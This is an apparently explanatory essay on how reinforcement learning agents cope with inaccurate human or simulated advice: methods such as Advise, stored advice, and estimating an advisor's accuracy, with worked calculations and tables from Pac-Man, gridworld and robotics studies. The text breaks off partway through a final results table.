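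Which settings work also depends on the size of the task. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six board with four cars and 33,360 states, kept all the settings, and gave moderate feedback over 50,000 episodes. Advise still learned faster than the agent without advice, but the other three methods made almost no difference. The decay that limits the damage from wrong labels also discards correct ones. At d = 0.001, a label's influence lasts about 1,000 steps, and on a large board the agent may not return to the same state in that time.

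### Better advice matters more than more advice

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* varied the consistency and frequency of action advice separately. Its simulated robot must wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way, a task with 53 states and seven actions. The robot earns 1 point for finishing and loses 0.01 for most other steps. A mistake, such as wiping where the cup stands, loses 1 point and ends the attempt. The advisor was an agent that had already learned the task.

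With advice on a quarter of the steps, learners whose advisor had a consistency (C) of 0.95 did about as well as those with a perfect advisor. At C = 0.8, they did about as well as learners with no advisor. Raising the frequency of advice from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 or 1 did not improve results considerably at any level of consistency, and at C = 0.75 it tended to lower the reward slightly.

A drop in C from 0.95 to 0.8 matters this much because one mistake can end an attempt. If a task takes twelve steps and the advisor has a 25% chance of giving advice at each one, the chance of receiving no wrong advice is 86% at C = 0.95 and 54% at C = 0.8. If the advisor gives advice at every step, these chances fall to 54% and 7%. Not every wrong recommendation ends the attempt, but each additional one makes failure more likely.

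The advice at C = 0.75 was still useful. If the errors are spread evenly over the other six actions, a recommendation favours the recommended action over any other by 18 to 1. An agent that treated the advice as evidence could have gained a lot from it, but these learners simply carried it out. The results for the study's "learner obedience" setting are consistent with this. Learners that followed only a quarter of the recommendations did much better than fully obedient ones when consistency was low, and with a perfect advisor they still collected far more reward than learners without advice.

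The study also found that the agent that performed best at the task was not the best advisor. This agent had specialised in the shorter of two routes and earned an average reward of 0.11 per episode. Another agent had practised both routes about equally and earned roughly zero, but learners did better with its advice because the specialist had never visited some of the states where beginners need help.

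### Good advice that the agent only half believes

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) plots reward against the advisor's stated uncertainty, u. The advice does not become less accurate as u rises, so the experiment measures how much reward an agent loses by discounting sound advice.

The agent crosses a 12 × 12 frozen lake on which a fifth of the squares are holes. It earns 1 point for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise, so it can collect at most 10,000 points in 10,000 episodes. Before learning starts, the advisor rates some squares from −2 to +2, and the method merges these ratings with the agent's starting policy. An agent without advice collected 698 points on average over 30 runs.

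| Stated uncertainty u | Simulated advisor, all squares | Simulated advisor, holes and goal only | Human, 10% of squares | Human, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The merging formula explains the losses. Each of the four moves starts with a probability of 25%. Before the agent rescales the four probabilities, a rating of −2 for a hole cuts the probability of stepping into it to 0 at u = 0, to about 6% at u = 0.2 and only to 21% at u = 0.8. The shortest crossing takes 22 moves, so small risks add up. When u rises from 0 to 0.4, the agent with advice on every square keeps 81% of its reward, while the one with advice on 5% of squares keeps 27%.

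Only one of the twenty averages, 524, is below that of the agent without advice. At u = 0.6 and above, Dagenais and David found no statistically significant difference from that agent. So doubting good advice wastes most of its value but seldom makes it harmful. The human advisor in these tests was one of the two researchers and knew the whole map, so the results provide little evidence about mistaken advisors.

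### What happens to an error that the agent stores

The robot in the table-cleaning study uses each recommendation once and then discards it, so a wrong recommendation does harm only once. Bignold and colleagues had their agent store recommendations and follow them again whenever it returned to the same state. They tested this on mountain car with simulated advisors. One advisor was set to match figures from an earlier trial with people, giving recommendations on 47.3% of steps, of which 94.87% were correct.

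An agent that always followed stored advice did very well for the first few episodes. As it accumulated wrong recommendations, it lost the ability to build momentum and eventually got stuck. Bignold and colleagues prevented this with probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent follows stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often over time. This agent learned the task almost immediately and needed only 255 recommendations on average, while an agent that did not retain its advice received 134,590.

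The saving has a drawback, because the advisor can comment on each state only once. In Advise, later correct labels can outweigh a wrong one, but here a wrong recommendation keeps affecting the agent until its influence fades. With a second advisor, correct 47.4% of the time and available on 23.7% of steps, the agent that stored advice did worse than the one that forgot it. Storing advice increases how often the agent follows both correct and wrong recommendations. The agent that forgets follows a wrong recommendation on about 12% of its steps, while the agent that stores advice initially does so on about 42% of its visits to states on which it has advice. For the more accurate advisor, the same calculation gives 2% and 4%, while the share of steps with correct guidance rises from 45% to 76%.

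One of their results does not fit this account. With right-or-wrong feedback that was correct only 48% of the time, about the rate expected from chance, the agent that stored the feedback still learned faster than an agent without an advisor. Bad feedback may do unusually little harm in mountain car, because pushing steadily in an arbitrary direction can build more momentum than changing direction often.

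An exact state seldom recurs when positions and speeds vary continuously, so later versions apply stored advice to similar states as well. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped states into clusters and stored one recommendation per cluster. Cart pole had only three clusters, so a single wrong recommendation could affect a large share of the game. Advice that was correct for one state could also be wrong for another in the same cluster, because pushing left might save the pole in the first and drop it in the second. The probability of reuse fell by 5% at every step, so neither kind of error lasted long. With the more accurate of the two advisors above, storing advice brought success about 100 episodes sooner. The poorer advisor was right 47% of the time, which is slightly worse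 than choosing at random between cart pole's two actions, and the agent did worse with its advice than without it, whether or not the advice was stored.

Rules spread advice even further. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving simulation in which two rules helped the agent about as much as 232 recommendations for single states. A mistake in one of those rules would presumably spread just as widely.

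Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with a neural network that checks whether the agent's recent history resembles one in which it received advice. In cart pole, the agent reused advice about 28,000 times with the network, compared with 6,000 with the clusters and 18 with exact matching. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity sped up early training but later kept the agent from settling on a good policy, even though the advisor was always correct. When the advisor's accuracy fell to 90%, the method was as sensitive to the errors as the alternatives, because it checks whether situations are similar but doesn't evaluate the advice.

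### Where bad advice becomes worse than none

For an agent that simply follows recommendations, the break-even point depends on the stakes. Let g be what the agent gains by following a correct recommendation instead of its own choice, and l what it loses by following a wrong one. Advice helps on average if C × g is greater than (1 − C) × l, or

C > l / (g + l)

If the loss l from a wrong recommendation equals the gain g from a correct one, the advisor has to be right more than half the time for its advice to help. If l is four times g, the threshold is 80%, which is about where the advantage disappeared in the table-cleaning task. The threshold also rises during training, because g shrinks as the agent's own choices improve, while l can stay as large as ever. If g falls to a tenth of l, the advisor has to be right 91% of the time. This is why advice that speeds up early learning can hold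 the agent back later, and why so many of these methods reduce the advice's influence over time.

For the older methods, the threshold depends on reward size, decay and how often the advisor gives feedback. In Pac-Man, action biasing and reward shaping still gained reward at C = 0.8 and lost it at 0.55, while control sharing already lost slightly at 0.8. With bad enough advice, all of these methods lose reward, and they lose more if the advisor comments more often.

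Advise has a different curve, because it can benefit from labels that are only partly informative. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a label carries 1 bit of information at C = 1, 0.71 at 0.95, 0.28 at 0.8 and less than 0.01 at 0.55. The first few errors therefore reduce the value of the advice the most, and that value then shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. In principle it rises again below 0.5, where the agent can reverse the labels. All of this assumes that the agent knows C, which Griffith and colleagues supplied in these comparisons.

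## How can an agent find out an advisor's accuracy, and what does a wrong value cost?

Outside such experiments, the true C is unknown, so a designer has to guess it or let the agent estimate it, and either value can be wrong. In Advise, the assumed consistency Ĉ sets how much each label adds to the log-odds, so an error in Ĉ affects every label. If the agent assumes 0.8 and the true value is 0.55, each label adds log 4 instead of log 1.22, about 6.9 times as much as it should.

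### Too low, too high and on the wrong side

Suppose the agent initially gives one of Pac-Man's moves an even chance of being right, and the advisor then says "right" three more times than "wrong" about it. With Ĉ = 0.8, the agent puts the odds that the move is right at 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the true C is 0.55, the odds should be only 1.8 to 1, a probability of 0.65, so the agent is far too confident.

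If the agent assumes an accuracy of 0.55 when the true value is 0.8, a lead of three labels raises its confidence to only 0.65, when the evidence supports 0.98. It would need a lead of about 21 labels to reach 0.98. It still favours the correct conclusion, though, and meanwhile keeps learning from its own rewards.

If the agent assumes a value of C on the wrong side of 0.5, it reverses the evidence. For example, if C is 0.2 and the agent assumes 0.8, it puts the odds at 64 to 1 in favour of a move when the correct odds are 64 to 1 against.

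The size of these losses can be compared in bits. Take an agent that gives a move an even chance and then receives one label. On average, the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth changes by

C × log₂(2Ĉ) + (1 − C) × log₂(2(1 − Ĉ))

A positive result means the label improved the agent's beliefs, and a negative one means the agent would have done better to ignore it.

| True C | Assumed 0.55 | Assumed 0.8 | Assumed 0.95 |
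|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.77 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.99 |
| 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.92 | −2.47 |

A low estimate of C never causes a large loss, even when the advisor is usually wrong, but a high estimate can cause a loss several times larger than the gain from a perfect label. An agent that assumes C is 0.8 does worse by listening to any advisor whose true C is below about 0.66, including many who are better than chance.

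### Is it safer to guess high?

The first experiment seemed to favour overestimating C. Griffith and colleagues tested Ĉ values of 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0 in both of their games, with an advisor with C = 0.8 who commented on half of the agent's actions. The agent learned about as fast with Ĉ = 0.55 as it did without an advisor, and faster with Ĉ = 1.0 than with the correct value. They warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is very rare, but still recommend the "closest overestimate" of C.

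An overestimate can help, even though it makes the agent's beliefs less accurate, because the agent wastes fewer moves on exploration. Advise chooses moves at random, in proportion to their probability of being the best. Suppose Pac-Man has learned nothing from rewards yet and has been told "right" once, for going up. With the correct Ĉ of 0.8, up has a 57% chance of being the best of the four moves, so the agent goes up 57% of the time and picks the best move 39% of the time. With Ĉ close to 1, it almost always goes up, and so picks the best move about 57% of the time.

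As Ĉ approaches 1, the agent takes whichever action has the highest count Δ, and its own rewards only break ties. If a mistaken "right" gives a bad action the highest Δ, the agent repeats that action until the advisor's "wrong" comments cancel the mistake. With C = 0.8, this takes about three more visits on average if the advisor comments on half of all actions, and about 170 if it comments on only 1%.

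The advice to guess high has little support. In a shorter 2013 paper on the same experiment, Griffith and colleagues called the gain slight and recommended a value as close to the truth as possible. The idea of overestimating probably came from a reviewer of the longer paper, who thought it best to "err upward". Griffith and colleagues replied that they had adopted the reviewers' minor suggestions about the text. The same reviewer had asked for tests with feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, where an overestimate should do the most damage, but the lowest rate in the published comparisons was 10%.

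The 2013 test also used an advisor who was right four times out of five. Later experiments on the small Pac-Man board kept Ĉ at 0.8 but made the advisor less accurate. Yamagata and colleagues, whose advisor commented on a fifth of the agent's actions, describe the effect of a wrong value on performance as severe. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) set the true C to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent did poorly whenever C was not 0.8. Failure is expected at 0.4 and 0.2, because the agent treats advice that is usually wrong as usually right. The result at 0.6 is more direct evidence against guessing high, because there the agent overestimates the advisor's accuracy but is still correct to treat the advice as usually right.

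The original advice might still hold for overestimates closer to 0.6 than 0.8 is, but a designer who knows C well enough to pick the closest overestimate hardly needs one. Even a slight overestimate can mislead the agent. If an advisor's accuracy is 0.48, an agent that assumes 0.52 will treat the advisor as right more often than wrong, when the reverse is true.

Research on a related problem, reward learning, reaches the opposite recommendation. In reward learning, a robot has no reward signal and infers what a person wants from the person's choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a common model in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). The coefficient β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Choices are random when β is 0 and approach perfection as β grows. If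 two options differ in reward by d, the log-odds of choosing the better one are β × d, so β plays much the same role as log(C / (1 − C)) does in Advise.

In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, and they give three reasons. First, if the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the choices whatever β the robot assumes, so a low value makes the robot less confident but doesn't mislead it. Second, a higher assumed β always makes the robot more confident. Third, when the person does make a mistake, the probability the robot's model gives that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A mistaken label has a similar effect in Advise, where it divides the odds of the truth by 4 at Ĉ = 0.8, by 19 at 0.95 and by 99 at 0.99.

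*I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves a similar result about robots that misjudge which behaviours a person can demonstrate. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, and one that underestimates them learns nothing.

The comparison with reward learning isn't exact, because those robots had only the person's choices to learn from, while an agent like Pac-Man can eventually use its own rewards to correct a bad label. Even so, a high guess makes sense only if the designer already knows that the advisor's accuracy is well above chance and that the advisor will comment often. Without that knowledge, a low guess is better.

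### Estimating accuracy and the right move together

Griffith and colleagues named estimating C during learning as a main direction for future work. This is difficult because the agent starts out knowing neither C nor which moves are optimal. It could find C by counting how many labels were correct if it knew the optimal moves, but to work out the optimal moves from the labels, it would need to know C.

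Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for such problems, starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Yamagata and colleagues apply it to each combination of state and move, using a hidden variable that is 1 if the move is optimal in that state and 0 if it is not. The agent never observes this variable, but its reward policy provides q, the probability that the move is optimal based on rewards alone.

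The expectation step updates that opinion with the labels. With only two moves to choose from, and labels on one of them, the probability that the labelled move is optimal becomes

P = q × Ĉ^Δ / [q × Ĉ^Δ + (1 − q) × (1 − Ĉ)^Δ]

which is the rule from Advise with q as the starting probability. With more than two moves, the second term in the denominator becomes a sum over the other moves, each taken in turn as the best one.

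The maximisation step then re-estimates C. If the advisor has said "right" u times and "wrong" v times, the "right" labels are correct with probability P and the "wrong" labels with probability 1 − P. The new estimate is the expected share of correct labels:

Ĉ = [P × u + (1 − P) × v] / (u + v)

The agent repeats both steps until Ĉ stops changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose Pac-Man can go only up or down, and the advisor has labelled moving up "right" three times and "wrong" once, so Δ is 2. Based on its rewards, the agent assigns moving up a probability of 0.7, and Ĉ starts at 0.5. At that value the labels carry no weight, so P stays at 0.7, and the new estimate is (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) / 4 = 0.60. In the second round, P is 0.7 × 0.36 / (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16) = 0.84, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The estimate rises again because the first increase gave the labels more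 weight, which raised P.

| Agent's belief in up, from rewards | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The labels are the same in all three rows. An agent that already favours up concludes that the advisor is fairly good. An agent that favours down concludes that the same advisor is usually wrong, so it reverses the advisor's later labels. An agent with no preference learns nothing about the advisor.

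### Why labels alone can't settle it

The symmetry in the table comes from the problem itself. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" are equally likely from an advisor with C = 0.75 judging a good move and an advisor with C = 0.25 judging a bad one. More generally, swapping all optimal and non-optimal moves and replacing C with 1 − C leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. In statistical terms, C is not identifiable from the labels. More labels of the same kind don't help, because both explanations still fit them equally well.

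The estimator can even miss both explanations. With six "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, values of C near 0.75 and 0.25 each fit the labels about 44% better than 0.5 does. An undecided agent that starts at exactly 0.5 still stays there, because nothing in the calculation favours either direction.

Researchers who collect labels from crowds of online workers have the same problem, and they usually handle it by making an assumption about the workers' accuracy. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the common ones for a model in which each worker answers correctly with a fixed probability: every worker is right at least half the time, the average worker is, or one particular worker is. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) likewise assumes that workers' average accuracy is strictly above chance. These assumptions are reasonable for a large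 crowd of mostly honest workers, but an agent can learn little from them about a single advisor whose reliability is in doubt.

A reinforcement learning agent can use its rewards as an independent check on the advisor, which is the role of q. The assumption that each state has exactly one best move also helps if there are more than two moves. For example, an advisor who praises three of Pac-Man's four moves and condemns the other must be wrong at least twice, while one who praises one and condemns three may be entirely correct. With only two moves, the assumption doesn't help, because an advisor who praises one and condemns the other may be right about both or wrong about both.

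The estimator's first application had only two actions. In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) trained a wrist-worn device to choose between low-power and high-power ways of processing its motion data. A computer in the home labelled the choices by comparing the device's results with those from infrared sensors and depth cameras. The labels came from real sensors, so they had no preset error rate. The agent learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and ended with a higher reward. But nobody knew the sensors' true C, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates were accurate.

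The check is only as reliable as the agent's own judgement. For example, in the corridor where the ghost usually traps Pac-Man, the agent's early rewards favour the step towards the pellet. A good advisor says "wrong" three times and, by mistake, "right" once. If q for the step is 0.7, the estimate of the advisor's C is 0.40 after one round and eventually falls to 0.28, so the agent treats correct warnings as encouragement to take the step.

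Yamagata and colleagues also use the agent's exploration policy as q, which makes q far more extreme than the evidence justifies. With Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.05, one collision with the ghost lowers a move's Q-value by about 25 points, enough to bring its probability almost to zero. The agent's conclusion is correct in this case, but a single misleading experience would make it just as certain, and it would then count the advisor's disagreement as an error.

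The estimator takes q from the reward policy alone, before the agent multiplies it by the feedback policy. If it used the combined policy, the advisor's labels would count as evidence of their own accuracy. The estimate still depends partly on the labels, because they influence which moves the agent tries and therefore which rewards it sees.

A cruder approach measures agreement between the advisor and the agent without a probability model. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, trained an agent to find objects in a copy of the video game Minecraft, with a simulated advisor recommending actions. The agent multiplies its trust value for the advisor by 1.004 when the recommendation matches the choice of its own neural network and by 0.998 when it doesn't, with a small correction that pulls the value towards one half. This rule lowers trust in an advisor that is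 right while the agent is still wrong. Lin and colleagues found that the check slightly slowed learning when the advisor was perfect. Expectation-maximisation also relies on agreement, but it takes into account how sure the agent is, so disagreement doesn't count against the advisor when the agent has no preference.

### From many small estimates to one

A single state-move pair rarely has enough labels for a useful estimate. One label can show only whether the advisor agrees with the agent. If that label is "right" and q = 0.7, each round multiplies the odds of a correct label by 7/3, so Ĉ rises from 0.5 to 0.70, 0.84 and 0.93, and continues towards 1. If q = 0.3, Ĉ falls towards 0.

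Yamagata and colleagues therefore average these local estimates into one value for the advisor. Whenever the agent makes a move in a state, it shifts the overall estimate towards the local one:

Ĉ ← Ĉ + w × [Ĉ(s, a) − Ĉ]

The agent updates only for the states and moves it experiences, so the average measures the advisor's accuracy where the agent currently needs it.

The weight w depends on how precise the two estimates are. Precision, λ, is the inverse of the expected squared error. The weight that makes the error of the new average as small as possible is

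w = λ(s, a) / [λ(s, a) + λ]

where λ(s, a) is the precision of the local estimate and λ that of the running average. In theory, the precision of the average then grows by λ(s, a), so w keeps shrinking as evidence accumulates, and eventually the estimate would hardly move. To prevent this, the agent multiplies the old λ by 0.98 before adding the new term. If every local estimate were equally precise, λ would level off at 50 times λ(s, a) and w at 1/51, so the result would be roughly an average over the last fifty moves. The decay lets Ĉ follow an advisor who changes, at the price of a permanent jitter. The 2019 version used a simpler rule, with a base weight of 1/16 that rose or fell with the quality of the local evidence.

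The agent can't measure the precision of a local estimate directly, so Yamagata and colleagues substitute the sum of the absolute Q-values of all the moves in the state, multiplied by the number of labels there. Q-values start at zero, so a state about which the agent has learned nothing has no weight in Ĉ. After the first win on the small board, the Q-value of the winning move is about 25. With four labels, that state has a weight of about 100, while the state before it still has a weight close to zero.

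But a large Q-value isn't necessarily accurate. A state next to a win or a collision gets more weight than a state where a good move gains one pellet, even if the agent has learned both equally well. The method's designers acknowledge that it also depends on starting the Q-values at or near zero, and they leave a better measure to future work.

Another weakness of the formula for w is that it assumes errors in the local estimate are independent of errors in the running average. If Pac-Man visits a square thirty times but the agent has only two labels there, the agent averages in those same two labels repeatedly. Its confidence in Ĉ can then grow without any new evidence about the advisor.

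### Keeping a range of possible values

Expectation-maximisation produces a single estimate of C, with no indication of how many labels it is based on. Erskine and colleagues instead use variational inference, which keeps a probability distribution over C and alternates between updating it and updating the probabilities that each move is optimal.

The distribution over C is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which behave like counts of correct and mistaken labels. Its mean is a / (a + b). Before learning starts, the designer sets both parameters to express a prior belief about the advisor. The agent then adds the expected number of correct labels to a and the expected number of mistaken ones to b. If the agent thinks a move has a 0.84 probability of being optimal, a "right" label for that move adds 0.84 to a and 0.16 to b. The agent pools labels from all states, so it doesn't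 need a separate estimate for a rarely visited square with only two labels.

The agent chooses a move by multiplying its reward policy by the labels' weight, as in Advise, but the weight per label is now the average of log(C / (1 − C)) over the whole distribution. This average equals ψ(a) − ψ(b), where ψ is the digamma function, which is closely related to the logarithm. The effect is easiest to see when the prior is flat (a = b = 1) and the agent is assumed to know which labels are correct.

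| Correct and mistaken labels | Odds multiplier, best single estimate of C | Odds multiplier, distribution over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Infinite | 2.7 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 30 and 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

An agent that keeps only a single estimate of the advisor's accuracy treats the advisor as infallible after one correct label, and it trusts an advisor who got 30 of 40 labels right no more than one who got three of four right. Keeping a distribution over possible accuracies lets the agent begin cautiously and give each label more weight as its record of the advisor grows. Erskine and colleagues expect this to matter most when feedback is sparse.

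The prior can also resolve the ambiguity in the labels. If most of the prior lies above 0.5, an agent that is undecided about a move will treat three "right" labels and one "wrong" as evidence that both the advisor and the move are good. This is a weaker form of the crowd researchers' assumption, since enough contrary evidence can overturn it.

How soft it is depends on the values of a and b. For their grid-world experiments, Erskine and colleagues list a prior of a = 90 and b = 10 for every advisor, equivalent to a hundred imaginary labels with ninety correct. An agent with this prior multiplies the odds by about 9.4 for the first label it receives. One advisor in those experiments had a C of 0.3, and even if the agent could tell which of that advisor's labels were correct, it would need 200 of them before the mean of its distribution fell to 0.5. So the prior keeps the agent from overreacting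 to a few labels, but it also delays the discovery of a bad advisor.

A beta distribution with a and b above 1 has only one peak, so it cannot represent every kind of doubt about an advisor's accuracy. When accuracies of 0.75 and 0.25 fit the labels equally well, the agent's belief should have two peaks with little in between. With only one peak, the agent must settle on one of these values or spread its belief across the middle. The method also still depends on the reward policy, because it uses that policy as the starting probability that each move is best.

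The choice of questions also affects the estimate. The 2025 method is mainly meant to save the advisor's time by asking only about moves whose value is most uncertain, but the agent learns the least about the advisor from labels on those moves. When a move has an even chance of being optimal, the agent counts either label as half correct and half mistaken. It could judge the advisor better by asking about moves it already understands, but those answers wouldn't help it choose a move.

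### What estimation gains and what it costs

Both research groups tested their estimators on the small Pac-Man board with one simulated advisor at a time, varying its C. Yamagata and colleagues took their advisor's answers from a Q-learning agent that had trained for 10,000 episodes and always cleared the board. They averaged 200 runs of 2,000 episodes. With estimation switched on, the agent learned faster the further the advisor's C was from 0.5, in either direction. An advisor with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8, so the agent must have learned that the first was usually wrong and started reversing its labels. With Ĉ fixed at 0.8, about four in five of the first advisor's comments would have misled the agent.

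They conclude that an agent that estimates C learns almost as fast as one given the true value. In tests with eight advisors at once, the estimates for all eight also converged on the true values.

Erskine and colleagues turned off their method for choosing questions and compared an agent that used a fixed Ĉ with one that estimated it. The agent with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 did well only when the advisor's true C was 0.8, while the estimating agent did well when C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The best result came from the fixed agent when C was 0.8, so knowing the correct value in advance was better than estimating it.

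A likely reason is that advice helps most at the start, when the agent knows least about the game, but at that stage it can learn very little about the advisor from its rewards. By the time it can judge the advisor well, it needs advice less. An agent that knows C from the beginning can give the first labels their full weight.

These results come from conditions that suit the estimators. The simulated advisors made independent errors at a constant rate, as the model assumes, and the reward signal was a sound guide to the optimal policy the advisors worked from. If the reward function were faulty, the agent would underestimate the accuracy of a good advisor whose advice conflicted with the rewards. Yamagata and colleagues see a practical use in this, since a low estimate can prompt the people running the system to check whether the advisor or the reward function is at fault.

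An agent can also get a value early by testing the advisor before learning begins. In their reward-learning experiments, Ghosal and colleagues gave the person four known reward functions, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best explained the answers. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted value gave much better results than the common default of β = 1 and performed about as well as the true value. It also improved learning when the person's errors were systematic, even though the model was built for random ones.

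For Pac-Man, a designer could ask the advisor to judge moves in positions where the right answer is obvious, such as one step from the last pellet with the ghost far away. Twenty such questions would measure a C of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.09. This would usually rule out an advisor who guesses at random, but it doesn't reliably separate a weak advisor from a harmful one, because an advisor with C = 0.55 would get fewer than half right about a quarter of the time. The test also measures accuracy only on the questions it contains. The advisor who mistakes the ghost for a prize would answer all of these correctly because the ghost is too far away for the mistake to matter.

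## How quickly does an agent learn to discount a bad advisor?

The estimators in the previous section move towards the true C, but the agent keeps acting on bad advice until the estimates are close. The delay depends on how much information each label provides about the advisor, which we can find with a short calculation.

### Counting the labels

Suppose the agent can check every label against the right answer. At first, it thinks the advisor is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or to guess at random. A guesser is 2.5 times as likely as the good advisor to give a wrong label (0.5 against 0.2), and the good advisor is 1.6 times as likely as a guesser to give a correct one (0.8 against 0.5).

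The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, measures how far one observation shifts the log-odds towards the true hypothesis on average. If labels are really correct with probability p, and the rival hypothesis gives them probability p′,

D = p ln(p / p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

For an advisor who is guessing, p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.8, so D is 0.223. Odds of 20 to 1 are log-odds of ln 20, or 3.00, so the agent needs about 13 labels to reach them (3.00 / 0.223). After 13 labels the log-odds average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so an unlucky agent may need twice as many.

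An advisor who is right 55% of the time is much harder to tell from a guesser. D falls to 0.0050, so the agent needs about 600 labels. Recommendations are easier to judge than labels, because a guesser choosing among four moves finds the best one only a quarter of the time. The agent can tell this guesser from an advisor who is right 80% of the time after checking four or five recommendations.

A learning agent can't check labels against the right answer, though. It can only compare them with its own judgement. In a state with two actions, if the agent picks the better one with probability q and its errors are independent of the advisor's, the two agree with probability

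Cq + (1 − C)(1 − q)

When q is 0.6, an advisor with C = 0.8 agrees with the agent 56% of the time, and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. D is then 0.00725, so the agent needs about 410 labels, rather than 13, to tell the two apart.

| Agent's own accuracy | Labels to tell a guesser from C = 0.8 | Labels to tell a guesser from C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 600 |
| 90% | 23 | 930 |
| 80% | 43 | 1,700 |
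| 70% | 100 | 3,700 |
| 60% | 410 | 15,000 |

For small differences, D is roughly 8 × (C − 0.5)² × (q − 0.5)², so halving the agent's own margin over chance quadruples the number of labels it needs. An agent therefore judges advisors poorly early in learning, when it most needs them. At that stage it takes hundreds of labels to identify a guesser, but only a few dozen once the agent knows the game well. Storing the labels helps a little, since the agent can rescore them once its judgement has improved.

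### Starting beliefs and good advisors dismissed

These figures assume even odds at the start. An agent that starts at 9 to 1 in the advisor's favour has to shift the odds by a factor of 180 to reach 20 to 1 against. That takes 23 labels instead of 13 if the agent can check them, or about 720 instead of 410 if it has to rely on its own judgement and is right 60% of the time.

The speed of learning also depends on the form of the prior. An agent that considers only two possibilities needs only about 34 checked labels to discount a bad advisor, even if it starts at 99 to 1 in the advisor's favour. With the previous section's prior of ninety imaginary correct labels and ten mistaken ones, a guesser's estimated accuracy would still be 0.6 after 300 checked labels. If the prior gives a bad advisor zero probability, the agent will never learn to discount one, however many mistakes it sees.

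The agent can also wrongly dismiss a good advisor. Suppose it treats its own choices as correct, although only 60% of them are. The advisor with C = 0.8 then contradicts it on 44% of labels, and the agent counts each contradiction as the advisor's mistake. After about 21 labels, the agent puts the odds at 20 to 1 that this advisor is guessing. It reaches that conclusion nearly as fast as an agent with perfect checks would identify a real guesser. The agent's own accuracy would have to exceed about 77% for this method to favour the good advisor.

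An agent can avoid the error by accounting for its own uncertainty, as expectation-maximisation does, but then it needs the 410 labels. It must also estimate that uncertainty accurately. If the agent thinks it is right 60% of the time but is actually right 40% of the time, it will dismiss the same good advisor after about 140 labels.

### The advisor's quality as a hidden state

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) studies an agent with much more information to check advice against. The agent has a complete model of its task's rules and rewards, but it can't observe all of the current state. In Tag, a robot hunts a moving target whose position it usually can't observe. In RockSample, a rover uses an imperfect sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. Tasks like these are called partially observable Markov decision processes. The agent assigns a probability to each possible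 state and updates these probabilities, called its belief, with Bayes' rule after every observation.

Asmar and Kochenderfer add the advisor's quality to the hidden state. The advisor recommends each action with probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's value in the true state and λ measures the advisor's reliability. The model of human choice used for reward learning in the previous section has the same form. The agent considers five types of advisor, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, and holds a joint belief over states and types. After each recommendation, it multiplies the probability of every state-type pair by the probability that an advisor of that type would make that recommendation in that state.

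For example, suppose three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3. An advisor with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time, one with λ = 1 recommends them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and one with λ = 5 almost always recommends the best. In one experiment, the agent began with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the five advisor types. If it knew the state, a recommendation of the best action would lower the probability that the advisor is random only from 0.10 to 0.04. A recommendation of the worst action would raise it to 0.58 and nearly rule out the two best types. Because the model accounts for the size of a mistake, one blatant error can be more informative than several correct recommendations.

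The agent rarely knows the state, so an odd recommendation in Tag may mean either that the advisor is poor or that the target is somewhere unexpected. The joint belief splits the evidence between these two explanations.

The agents earned the following average rewards per trial when an advisor of constant quality gave a recommendation at every step. The RockSample figures are for a seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks.

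| Agent | Tag, true λ = 1 | Tag, true λ = 5 | RockSample, true λ = 1 | RockSample, true λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
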